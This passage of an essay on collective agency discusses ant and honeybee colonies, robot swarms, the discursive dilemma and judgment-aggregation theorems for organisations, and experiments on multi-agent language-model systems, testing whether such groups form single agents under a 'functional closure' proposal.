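With the invented values P = 50 and R = 1, that share is 17% in a colony of 10, 50% in a colony of 50 and 80% in a colony of 200. Exciting 80% of the ants takes more heat than exciting 17%, so the larger colony has a higher threshold, even though its ants are individually no more tolerant of heat. Nobody has identified the chemical, and the model shows only that such a balance would be enough to produce this effect.

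The colony's response thus depends on its size, though no ant needs to measure it. Gal and Kronauer conclude that the outcome is "more than a mere average" of the ants' opinions, and their data support this. It is less clear whether the colony benefits. They suggest that evacuation may be more burdensome for a large colony, which would make a higher threshold useful, but they didn't test this. The model belongs to a family that physicists use for magnets, and a magnet also settles into one of two states without pursuing a goal. The honeybee experiments are better evidence of agency, because a swarm that picks a good cavity gets something it needs.

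### The colony as a superorganism

Biologists have compared insect colonies with organisms for over a century. William Morton Wheeler, who introduced the term "superorganism" for such colonies, saw a "striking analogy between the ant colony and the cell colony" that makes up an animal's body. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* recounts that he likened the queen to an egg and the specialised castes to tissues, and that he could find no purpose in a colony beyond maintaining itself until it could reproduce.

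In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) imitated a predator by removing ants from *Temnothorax* colonies. The colony evacuated when they took ants from inside the nest, but withdrew into the nest when they took scouts from the edge of the explored area. This gives some support to the analogy between a colony and a single animal, which might flee from an attack on its body but pull back a bitten limb.

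The main objection is that an ant is much less like a cell than the analogy requires. Feinerman and Korman (2017) point out that colony members move and decide for themselves, and that their brains closely resemble those of solitary insects. A *Temnothorax* worker with access to all the nests can make her colony's decision alone, which no neuron could do for an animal. This is a good reason not to treat the members as mere parts, but the colony may still be an agent too, since what a worker could do alone may have little influence on what she contributes to the colony's choice.

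The philosophers and biologists who revived the idea of the superorganism after its decline in the 1960s mostly adopted a new criterion, under which a colony is a superorganism if natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them. Such selection may explain how colonies became so well organised, but it doesn't establish that a colony acts as a single agent. Selection also acts on whole Venus flytraps, for example, even though each plant's traps work independently.

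### Maintenance inside the hive

In *Revising the Superorganism* (2019), Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno extend the organisational approach, from which the idea of closure of constraints comes, to insect societies. They oppose the mainstream view that colonies are self-organised, meaning that everything results from local interactions with no higher level of control. Two of them had previously argued that a multicellular agent needs a regulatory centre.

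Canciani and colleagues use the honeybee worker's changing jobs as their example. She typically nurses the young until she is about 11 days old, builds and maintains comb until about 18 days, and then forages. A hormone drives the change. Foragers pass younger bees a chemical that delays them from starting to forage, so when foragers are scarce, younger bees start sooner and the shortage corrects itself. Canciani and colleagues accept that this is ordinary feedback and call the chemical a first-order signal.

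Canciani and colleagues argue that signals from the queen and the brood differ from the workers' own signals because the queen and brood are not part of the workforce whose balance these signals adjust. The queen's pheromone and a chemical from older brood slow the workers' development, while a chemical from younger brood speeds it up. After a swarm settles in a new home, it takes at least three weeks to raise new workers, and some old foragers become nurses again. Canciani and colleagues suggest that these second-order signals cause the reversal.

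They make a similar case about raising queens. Any fertilised honeybee egg can become a queen or a worker. Nest workers build a large cell for a future queen, and nurses feed her royal jelly, which changes how her genes work. Common wasps stop building if their queen is gone, but honeybees that lose their queen build cells for a replacement, so the honeybee queen doesn't control the process.

The hive also contains the kind of loop that closure requires. A comb cell shapes a larva's growth without being used up, so it is a constraint. The larva becomes a worker, and workers build and repair comb. Nurses feed the queen, who lays the eggs that replace the nurses. These dependencies are much stronger than a starling's dependence on the flock for protection.

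A defender of self-organisation can reply that the second level is only a slower part of the same feedback. The amount of brood depends on how many nurses feed it and how much food the foragers bring, so the brood's signals eventually respond to the workforce. This seems right, and it makes "top-down control" too strong a description. But it barely weakens the claim about closure, which needs only mutual dependence.

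A honeybee colony therefore has both mutual maintenance and a way to consolidate decisions, though perhaps not both at full strength at the same time. A swarm hanging from a branch has no comb or brood, so the maintenance loop that runs through them is broken while the swarm chooses a nest site. That choice allows the loop to start again. This is close to Arnellos and Moreno's requirement that an agent's actions help maintain the organisation that produces them.

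### Robots and the observer

Vega and Nowzari argue that whether a robot group is a swarm depends on the observer, even though engineers can read the robots' program. They separate what an observer can measure, such as positions, from hidden states, such as the controllers. For instance, a group counts as "milling" if its average speed is above zero and its members are all the same distance from their centre, which an observer can check from a film. In their view, however, "swarm" refers to the process behind the pattern, so whether a group counts as one depends on what the observer already knows or assumes about that process.

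Engineers reportedly tend to call a drone light show a swarm because the drones succeed in making a picture, while biologists disagree because of how the picture is made. The two groups could know the same facts about the drones and still disagree, so part of the dispute is about what "swarm" means. The rest is often due to not knowing how the drones work, which people could learn by reading the program. This makes the classification hard to observe, but it doesn't make it subjective.

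Kaminka's robots show how much a flat group can achieve. The robots search for objects or collect cans, and they learn only how to react when they are about to collide. A robot that saves only its own time may delay the others, so each robot's reward also includes an estimate of its effect on them. With these rewards, the choice that is best for each robot is also best for the group, even though the robots don't communicate with their neighbours and none can measure the group's total.

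An observer could predict such a group well by treating it as one agent that wants to collect as much as possible. The robots also change their rules through learning, so the theorem about members with fixed rules doesn't rule out a group agent. But the group never forms a joint result that then directs the robots. The designer did that consolidation beforehand by working out a reward that makes the robots' separate choices fit together. Under functional closure, this group would count as open, which seems correct here.

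### Does merging control make one agent?

*Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews et al., 2017) describes mobile robots that physically attach to one another and hand over control to one unit, the "brain" of the joined body. The other units send it information and carry out its commands. If the body splits, each piece has its own brain again. The body can also drop a faulty unit, and another unit can take over if the brain fails.

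Later work removed the need for contact. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (2024), Zhu and colleagues had flying and ground robots arrange themselves into a temporary hierarchy, with one robot at the top, and rearrange it when robots joined, left or failed.

Merging gives the robots a selector, the brain unit. Whether it also makes them a single agent depends on how the brain unit uses the other robots. If it steers by its own sensors alone, the others only add wheels and don't affect where the body goes. If a light seen only by the rearmost robot can make the whole body turn, the robots' separate inputs do feed into one action. The case for a group agent is also stronger because the brain unit can be replaced, which means the body's unity comes from how the robots are arranged rather than from any particular robot.

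Honeybees pool evidence and commit to one nest site without putting any bee in control, which shows that a collective can count as a single agent without its members merging. A drone show suggests that central control isn't enough to make a collective a single agent, since one plan can direct hundreds of drones that contribute nothing to it.

The mergeable robots would still make a good test of functional closure, because the same units can work with or without a shared selector. The planned Concordia simulation lacks this comparison. An experimenter could give a group of robots a task in which each senses only part of a threat, then run it under three conditions. The robots would be joined in the first, separate but able to signal to their neighbours in the second, and separate but using the bees' stop signals and quorum in the third. If the robots in the third condition avoided the threat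 as reliably as the joined robots, a central controller would be one way to consolidate a decision but not a requirement for being a single agent.

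## Organisations: arguments and theorems about group agency

Ionescu and colleagues suggest only in passing that some organisations might be individuals, but philosophers have argued about this for decades. Organisations are easier to study than swarms in one respect, because they usually have written rules for turning members' opinions into decisions.

### Decision structures

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because it has an internal decision structure. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes this structure as an organisation chart and rules for making corporate decisions. The chart and the rules together turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation.

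Suppose a bus company's drivers want to keep a rural route, its accountant wants to drop it, and the board votes to drop it. A manager who argued for keeping the route then takes down the timetables. His own wishes don't explain this, but someone who knows the company's decision structure can redescribe his action as the company dropping the route.

French's structure is close to what functional closure requires. The chart corresponds to the layers inside the video game guard, and the board's voting rule corresponds to the guard's selector. But a company's official structure may not be the one it uses. If the board approves whatever the founder wants, the chart describes a procedure that has no effect. We can use the check on selectors to test whether a change in the other directors' opinions would ever change the decision.

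Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He argued that the corporation shapes and carries out their intentions but has none of its own. He later added that only individual people have "intrinsic" intentionality, because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind. In his view, people speak of a corporation's intentions only as if it had them.

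The point about consciousness doesn't affect functional closure, which makes no claim about experience. The point about origins is more of a threat. If a company's view is always just what its members think, there is little reason to attribute it to the company. (Nor does it help that the law treats companies as persons. Fourie points out that newborn babies are legal persons too, although they can't make contracts.)

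List's definition of an agent comes from a theory he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent's beliefs have to fit together to guide what it does, so a group agent needs a way to keep its views consistent. List and Pettit (2002) ask in *Aggregating sets of judgments* whether a group can do this and still respond to what its members think.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and she broke it (Q). Each judge can answer only yes or no.

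| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes inconsistently commit the court to a valid contract, a breach and no liability. This happens because only one judge accepts both P and Q. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar problems to Poisson in 1837.

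Each judge can accept both P and Q, only P, only Q, or neither, which gives 64 combinations for three judges. Only six produce the paradox, and they are the six ways of assigning the opinions in the table to the judges. If the judges answered each question by tossing a coin, the paradox would arise about 9% of the time.

A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously when a majority accepts each of the reasons for it. List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Of three workers, one doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third thinks the loss of pay would be unbearable. Each reason has a majority of two to one, yet all three workers oppose the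 sacrifice.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can do so while meeting these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** if members exchange opinions with one another, the result stays the same.
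- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgments is rational if it is complete (it includes each proposition under consideration or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes any proposition under consideration that follows from those it includes). According to the theorem, when a group of two or more people judges at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", no rule that meets the three conditions always produces rational group judgments.

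The judges' opinions are enough to prove it for a group of three. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, P and Q together imply "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which the court has not accepted.

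For larger odd-numbered groups, we can add judges in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the same argument works. An even-numbered group can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, and the rule then has to treat the two alike. The proof also covers two-thirds rules and rules under which the minority wins, because it doesn't depend on majorities.

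List and Pettit accept that systematicity is demanding, since it prevents a group from treating reasons differently from conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that lets the rule vary from one proposition to another. The group's judgment on each proposition must still depend only on the votes on that proposition, and the group must accept whatever its members unanimously accept. For questions like the court's, the only rules that meet these conditions and always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships, in which the group adopts one person's judgments.

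A court can rationally take one of four positions: P and Q are both true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is. Given the opinions in the table, each position contradicts a majority on at least one proposition. To answer every question consistently, a court must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This partly answers Velasquez, because although the judges produce the court's view, nobody can work it out by asking what most of them think about the matter.

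### Deciding on reasons first

Groups avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions, or by leaving some questions unanswered. One way is the premise-based procedure, in which the group votes only on the reasons and lets the conclusion follow. The court then accepts P and Q and finds the defendant liable, although two judges disagree. The workers give up their pay rise, although all of them would have voted against doing so.

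List and Pettit describe other ways for a group to keep its judgments consistent, some of which leave it with little view of its own. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's judgments are as consistent as hers. A group can also give one person or a few people authority to settle conflicts, as many companies do with their directors.

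Another option is to accept a proposition only if a very large majority favours it. For k propositions, more than (k − 1)/k of the members must be in favour, which is more than two-thirds for the court's three questions. Each accepted proposition then has fewer than one-third of the members against it, so at least one member accepts them all. Since her judgments are consistent, so are the group's. The drawback is that three judges would have to be unanimous to decide anything.

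The dilemma also arises for groups that deal with one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Even if most members oppose cuts, the party must accept them or break an earlier promise. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by imposing reason on the group as a whole.

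If earlier judgments constrain later ones, the order of the questions can matter a great deal. The judges in the table could reach three different positions without changing their minds:

| Order of questions | Results of the first two votes | What the court must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, "P and Q" | Yes, yes | "P and Q" is true |
| P, "P and Q", Q | Yes, no | Q is false |
| Q, "P and Q", P | Yes, no | P is false |

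Two courts with identical members can hold opposite views because of their histories. A chair who knows the judges' opinions could choose the result by choosing the order in which the court decides the questions. List and Pettit point out that the propositions themselves don't determine which ones should count as reasons, and people often disagree about which should.

Real committees seem to be influenced by their own past decisions. *Group Actors* (Gehring and Marx, 2023) cites research finding that the committees that manage United Nations sanctions tend to follow informal rules based on precedent and decide fairly consistently, even though conditions for cooperation are hostile. This is suggestive, but a committee whose members never changed their minds would also look consistent. A better test would be whether decisions stay consistent after the membership changes.

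### Does consolidation amount to closure?

Under premise-based voting, the court finds the defendant liable because it has found a valid contract and a breach. This explanation uses only the court's own judgments, and the judges don't need to say what they think about liability. It illustrates Ionescu and colleagues' claim that events within a layer explain what the layer does. If the judges voted directly on liability, the court would find the defendant not liable, and the explanation would be that two of the three judges voted that way.

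The court's findings on P and Q still come from the individual judges. Someone who knows what every judge thinks can predict those findings better than someone who has only the court's record, so the findings are not informationally closed. Once the court has made them, however, both people can predict the verdict perfectly, so the verdict is informationally closed.

This suggests treating closure in organisations as a matter of degree, according to how many of a group's decisions follow from its earlier ones. But more closure isn't always better. An office that mechanically applied old rules to every case would have a lot of closure, but it would be a poor agent if nothing its staff noticed could change what it did, because an organisation learns about the world largely through its members.

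### Telling group agents from fronts

Outsiders can deal with a group that keeps its views consistent over time. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit argues that in practice only interpersonal interaction, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. The group agents that people recognise can all make contracts and commitments, as individuals can. He holds that they are agents in their own right and not fronts for individuals.

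Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. A tenants' association could have all five. It might try a petition after a letter fails, and the tenants might go along with its plans and let a committee speak for them. The committee would need a procedure for deciding what to say, and the association would need to be able to keep an agreement with the landlord.

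The landlord could test this by negotiating. If the committee asks for lower rent in March and in April denies having done so, it is a poor negotiating partner. If it corrects itself when he points out the contradiction, that is evidence that something keeps the association's views consistent.

But a shell company with one owner can pass this test. It can sign contracts and honour them, and its position will be consistent if the owner's is. Dictatorship is one of the ways around the impossibility theorem, so consistent behaviour can't distinguish a group agent from one person acting through a group. The check on selectors can distinguish them, because the shell company fails it, as a permanent dictatorship does.

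Pettit's criterion also excludes too much if it is meant to cover every kind of group. A honeybee swarm combines evidence from many scouts and acts on the result, but it can't make a contract. The criterion is better for identifying groups that can take on obligations than group agents in general.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such groups begin. In Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an existing group agent could do this. One answer is that the first step can be an agreement among individuals. If every tenant signs the association's rules, they adopt a procedure without already needing one, because unanimous agreement can't produce the dilemma. Later decisions can rely on that procedure.

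### Companies, markets and crowds

A group also needs resources to act on its decisions. Gehring and Marx describe a theory from the sociologist James Coleman and others, in which people create a corporate actor by pooling resources and adopting a constitution for using them. Gehring and Marx themselves measure collective agency by how autonomous a group is and how many resources it controls. These measures, together with functional closure, are useful for comparing three familiar kinds of group.

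| | Company | Market | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do contributions combine into one result? | Yes, a decision | Often, a price | Sometimes, such as a direction of movement |
| Does the result direct pooled resources? | Yes | No | No |
| Do past results commit the group? | Yes, through policies and contracts | No | No |
| Does the group renew its own parts? | Yes, its roles and rules | Very little | No |

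Markets are the hardest of the three to classify. A price can depend on many people's bids and affects what they do next, so a market has a process that combines information. It can even correct some inconsistencies. If gold costs more in one town than in another, traders buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it costs more until the gap shrinks. But each trader does this for her own profit, with her own money, and nobody is bound today by yesterday's price. The market therefore resembles a flock settling on a direction more than a court reaching a verdict. The firm that runs a stock exchange may well be a group agent, but it is distinct from the market.

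A crowd usually has even less organisation, although it can still influence its members. The philosopher Dave Elder-Vass uses the example of a queue. No one person in it can make everyone wait their turn, but the people and the norm they share can do so together. The queue doesn't use this influence to pursue any aim beyond each person's wish to reach the front.

### Can a group produce itself?

Elder-Vass's example comes from *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), in which Tomczyk argues that some groups are autonomous agents although they are not alive. She adopts three conditions from the enactivist tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies. An agent must mark itself off as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. She argues that a group can meet these conditions because its members create and enforce its norms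 by talking to one another.

Varela was more cautious about extending autopoiesis beyond biology. According to Tomczyk, he developed a wider notion of autonomy for systems that are organisationally closed but not biological, and treated autopoiesis as the form autonomy takes in biochemistry. On this view, a society might be autonomous without being autopoietic. Tomczyk also notes that Varela and Maturana tended to recognise only living things as autonomous agents.

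John Mingers cautions that an autopoietic system produces its own components, but other biological processes produce the people in a group. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, rather than people, as the components of social systems. In his theory, each communication combines information, an utterance and someone's understanding of it. Communications lead to further communications, as when a complaint leads to a meeting and the meeting to a memo. Events outside the system can affect it only once they become a subject of communication.

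This explains how a company can ignore a serious problem that nobody has reported. It is less convincing as a claim about all outside events, since a fire can destroy a factory before anyone mentions it. Luhmann could reply that the factory isn't part of the social system, but the company still may not survive the fire. Mingers also objects that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who take part in them.

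A broader problem for functional closure is that communications reproduce themselves in groups that nobody would call agents. A rumour survives because people who hear it repeat it. If this kind of closure were enough, a rumour would count as an agent as easily as a company would. Self-reproducing communication is evidence of agency only if it leads to decisions that direct the group.

The constraint-based account of closure seems more promising for organisations. A company's voting rule affects the outcome of a vote, but a vote normally leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule works as a constraint. Shareholders use such rules to appoint directors, directors create jobs and fill them, and the staff earn the money that keeps the company going. The company's roles and rules therefore help maintain one another. Courts and customers are also necessary, but they can be outside the closed set.

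### Members with lives of their own

Unlike most cells, the members of an organisation can leave. A driver who resigns from the bus company doesn't die, and the company can hire another. The company and any one employee therefore depend on each other only weakly, much like a flock and a starling. The roles depend on each other more strongly, because the buses stop if nobody drives them or nobody pays for fuel. So a company is a better candidate for closure if its parts are roles and rules, with people filling the roles.

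This also helps with Mingers's objection that people belong to many groups at once, which makes it hard to see how they could form the boundary of any of them. A woman who sits on the boards of two companies has two roles, and each company's rules determine what she can do for it. But the boundary is imperfect, because she may use what she learns at one company when she votes at the other, and the two boards may come to act alike. If several directors sat on both boards, it could become unclear whether there were two group agents or one.

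Members also keep their own aims, which can affect a group's views even if everyone follows the rules. In the court's premise-based procedure, Judge 2 believes there was a valid contract but thinks the defendant didn't break it. If she cares only about the verdict, she can vote that there wasn't a valid contract. The court then finds, by two votes to one, that there was no valid contract, and the defendant goes free, as she wanted. The court's position is still consistent, but two of its three judges believe there was a valid contract. Private aims needn't prevent a group from having a single view, but they can make that view less accurate.

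Critics can still say that group belief is shorthand for what members do. Gehring and Marx accept that nothing changes at the group level unless something changes among individuals, but they add that many different patterns of individual action can produce the same group decision. In a committee of five, for example, 16 of the 32 possible voting patterns pass a motion. Someone who wants to know what happens after the motion passes usually doesn't need to know which of the 16 occurred.

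The critic can reply, probably correctly, that a description of all the members, their votes and their rules would leave nothing out. But the same might be true of a complete description of someone's neurons, and people would still have reason to talk about her beliefs. The shorthand reading works well for a crowd, because "the crowd thought the match was over" means that most of the people in it thought so. It fails for the company whose workers gave up their pay rise, because the company took the view that the sacrifice was worth making and none of the workers believed that.

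## Systems built from several AI models: experiments

Ionescu and colleagues wrote their proposal with AI products in mind. They describe these products as distributed systems that coordinate "to give the appearance of a unified agent". Someone who types a question gets one reply, even if one model planned the answer, another looked up facts and a third checked the draft. An experimenter can test whether the unity is more than an appearance by logging every message, swapping one component and running the same case hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a company or a flock.

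In some of these systems, a developer arranges the models in a hierarchy, and one component issues the final answer. Others are loose populations of many agents that act separately and influence one another. The functional closure proposal treats a hierarchy as a possible individual and a population as open.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied small groups of agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents, all running GPT-4.1, each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback after each round was "too high" or "too low". The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's numbers, and they weren't told how many others were playing.

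Agents that all use the same strategy usually get stuck. Suppose the target is 263 and all ten agents keep halving the remaining range. They soon all say 26, for a total of 260, and then 27, for a total of 270. To win, seven of them have to say 26 while three say 27. Groups of people can solve the game reliably by taking on different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three randomised conditions. In the first, a plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

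The success rate didn't differ significantly between the conditions, but the agents' behaviour did. With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than the others, and instructing agents to think about others made this even more common. One agent picked 8, reasoning that this would cover the lower part of the range if anyone else chose 9 or 10. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

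Riedl also measured synergy and redundancy (the same information carried by several agents). One test checked whether two agents' current guesses together gave information about their next guesses that neither gave alone. Another measured how well three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error, and whether all three predicted it better than the best pair did.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
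|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the third agent add to the best pair? | Slightly | No | No |

Thinking about others made the groups more predictable, but fewer of them showed synergy. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the feedback they all receive, which makes the group stable but its members' information redundant. The abstract says that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives", which sounds stronger than this finding.

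The synergy results also depend heavily on the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed simple trends over time, only the third condition lacked significant synergy. When he instead removed the behavior expected from agents halving the range independently, only the third condition showed significant synergy. He reasonably prefers the second correction because it isolates coordination, but he accepts that the effect is fragile.

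Other researchers' score for boids and ayu compares a group-level feature with each member separately. It gave similarly weak evidence about Riedl's individual groups, as about 3.5% of them passed a threshold that about 5% should pass by chance. Riedl's argument relies on a small but highly significant shift across all the groups together.

Groups that had both synergy and redundancy did better, though neither predicted success by itself. This fits the game, since the agents need a common aim and different numbers. But the prompt in the third condition told agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to "complement the group", so the division of labour wasn't wholly spontaneous.

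Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 60% of the games with the plain prompt, 75% with personas, and 71% with personas and thinking about others. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model that had its highest success rate with thinking about others. Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck repeating its reasoning about what the other agents were doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

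These models are now old, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the rates still show how far the groups were from acting as one player. A single agent controlling all ten numbers could search the totals from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range each round.

The groups also had no consolidated internal process. Every guess affected the total, but the program running the game calculated it, and no part of the group used the ten guesses to decide what to do next. By the standard of functional closure, the groups were open even though many had stable roles, so a division of labour isn't enough to make a group a single agent.

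### How much synergy can prove

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, try to make talk of a whole beyond its parts more exact. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. For two sources and one outcome, the total information splits into four parts:

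total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Ordinary measurements give the total information and the information each source provides alone. This leaves three equations with four unknowns, so a researcher has to add a rule, and the choice of rule changes the answer. Suppose a vault opens only if two guards both turn their keys, and each guard decides by tossing a fair coin. The two decisions together give 0.81 bits of information about whether the vault opens. Riedl and Rosas use one method to calculate that 0.31 bits of this is synergy. They also describe a common rule that sets the redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source, which gives a synergy of 0.5 bits.

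Researchers also have to choose the parts, the outcome and the time scale. Riedl and Rosas say these choices limit what a claim of emergence can cover, and they recommend reporting at least one alternative. They also warn that synergy describes behaviour, so a claim about the mechanism needs further support, for example from removing a component.

The paper ranks evidence by what it allows researchers to do with synergy, from detecting it to locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and finally predicting it. It credits the guessing game with every step except prediction, for which it offers only a conjecture. This seems generous, given how much the synergy results changed with the method. The random assignment shows that the prompts changed how the agents behaved, but it can't show that the group was making decisions.

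Their most useful point for functional closure is that "integration" has two meanings. Parts can be integrated because they all carry the same information, or because they contribute different information that only works in combination (synergy). A flock with a common heading is integrated in the first sense. An agent with a selector arguably needs both kinds, since its components should offer different proposals before a decision and then all act on the same one. A high synergy score could reflect the differing proposals even if no decision followed.

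### Turning several agents into one

An experimenter can try replacing a whole designed hierarchy of agents with one model. Li (2026) did this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by rewriting each agent's role as a "skill", a set of instructions that a single model can follow when needed. For example, a team that solved maths problems had one agent to break the problem into steps, one to calculate and one to check. The replacement did all three jobs in a single response, under separate headings. Every agent and every replacement used GPT-4o-mini.

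| Task | Agents replaced | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, single agent | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3 | 94% | 92% | 56.2% |
| Writing Python code | 3 | 100% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 4 | 84% | 88% | 58.4% |

The single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than the team on average and took about half as long, mainly because the team had to keep passing the same material from one agent to the next.

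The evidence for equal quality is weaker than the table suggests. For the coding task, Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, so a program that did the wrong thing would still count as correct. Li also defines a faithful conversion as one that keeps the probability of each possible answer the same, a much stricter standard than similar accuracy.

According to Li, an exact conversion is possible only if the agents can take turns without losing information, respond only to a history they all share, and run on the same model. It fails if agents keep private information, work independently in parallel or have opposed aims. A coder and a reviewer that revise a program together can be converted, even though their jobs differ like those of the actor and critic in a reinforcement learning system.

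If one model can replace a team of models, that doesn't show the team was a single agent. When three clerks process a form in turn, they are still three people even if one clerk could do the whole job from the same file. The replacement shows only that dividing the work made no difference to the result.

Replaceability does show that the members of a convertible team respond only to a shared history. The team is therefore informationally closed at the level of its messages, for the same uninteresting reason that a layered agent is closed when its components have no memory. It also has no private states, so it is a poor candidate for interiority, if interiority is something that arises between a system's parts.

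A layered agent with two independent models and a selector is different, because Li says that a design that makes independent attempts and then picks the best can't be converted exactly. In a single response, the model would see its first attempt before writing its second, so the two would no longer be independent. This gives the proposal some support, because here keeping the components separate can affect what the agent does.

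Li's other experiments suggest a practical reason for having layers that has nothing to do with interiority. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from a list of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. Similar skills caused many of the errors, and early results suggest that it helps to sort the skills into categories and have the model choose a category first.

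Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that the advantage of several agents over one shrinks as models improve, because newer models can keep track of more material and use tools better. If so, developers may have divided some products into agents only to work around the limits of earlier models, and we could not reliably infer how a product is organised as an agent from the number of agents in it.

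### Populations that nobody designed

A population of agents can form without anyone planning it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "emergent collective agency" as a risk, meaning that a population acquires capabilities or goals that no single agent has. They consider it most relevant in open environments, where no authority governs all the agents, and where long-lived agents can change the platforms and informal rules that others rely on.

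This definition combines joint capabilities with joint goals, which functional closure would separate. An agent that writes convincing letters and an agent with a list of addresses can together run a mass mailing, whether or not anything in the pair aims to do so. Such a joint capability can be dangerous without a joint goal. Group failures don't require a joint goal either. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that reproduced familiar failures of human societies without instructions to do so, in settings such as competition for resources and collective decisions. Traffic jams are also failures that no single driver produces, and a jam is not usually considered an agent.

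Reid and colleagues cite the guessing game as evidence that agents organise themselves into goal-directed units, with roles that nobody assigned. The prompt didn't give specific agents specific roles, but it did encourage them to take complementary ones, and this didn't make them win more often. The game is better evidence that a few lines of text can change how a population coordinates than that a new agent has formed.

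*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another, so large populations of interacting agents do exist. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring whole populations, for instance by mapping which agents influence which, but say that the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist yet. Functional closure could make such monitoring more specific. Besides counting connections, an observer could look for a mechanism, such as a vote, a shared plan or a coordinator, that combines many agents' contributions into one decision that the agents then carry out.

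### What would count against the proposal

Of the three measures that Ionescu and colleagues suggest, decision opacity is the one that researchers could readily compute today. They would run an agent many times on the same inputs and calculate how uncertain its action remains. On its own this rewards coin tossing, but the logs allow a correction:

opacity from internal states = H(action | inputs) − H(action | inputs, proposals),

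where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the video game guard hears the same noise in 100 runs. In half of them the alarm model makes the stronger case, in the other half the hiding model does, and the selector follows the stronger case. An outsider is uncertain by 1 bit, while someone who reads the proposals isn't uncertain at all, so the guard scores 1. A guard whose selector ignores the proposals and tosses a coin scores 0, because reading them doesn't help. The single agent in Li's experiments writes out its steps under headings, so researchers could treat those steps as proposals and score it too.

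The density of internal interaction still needs a definition. Token count would be a poor measure, since Li removed more than half of the tokens with little effect on accuracy. An experimenter could test the coherence of the self-model by asking the agent which option it had rejected and checking the answer against the log. But Ionescu and colleagues expect added levels to make it harder for an agent to introspect on its decisions, so it is unclear whether a wrong answer would be evidence for or against their view.

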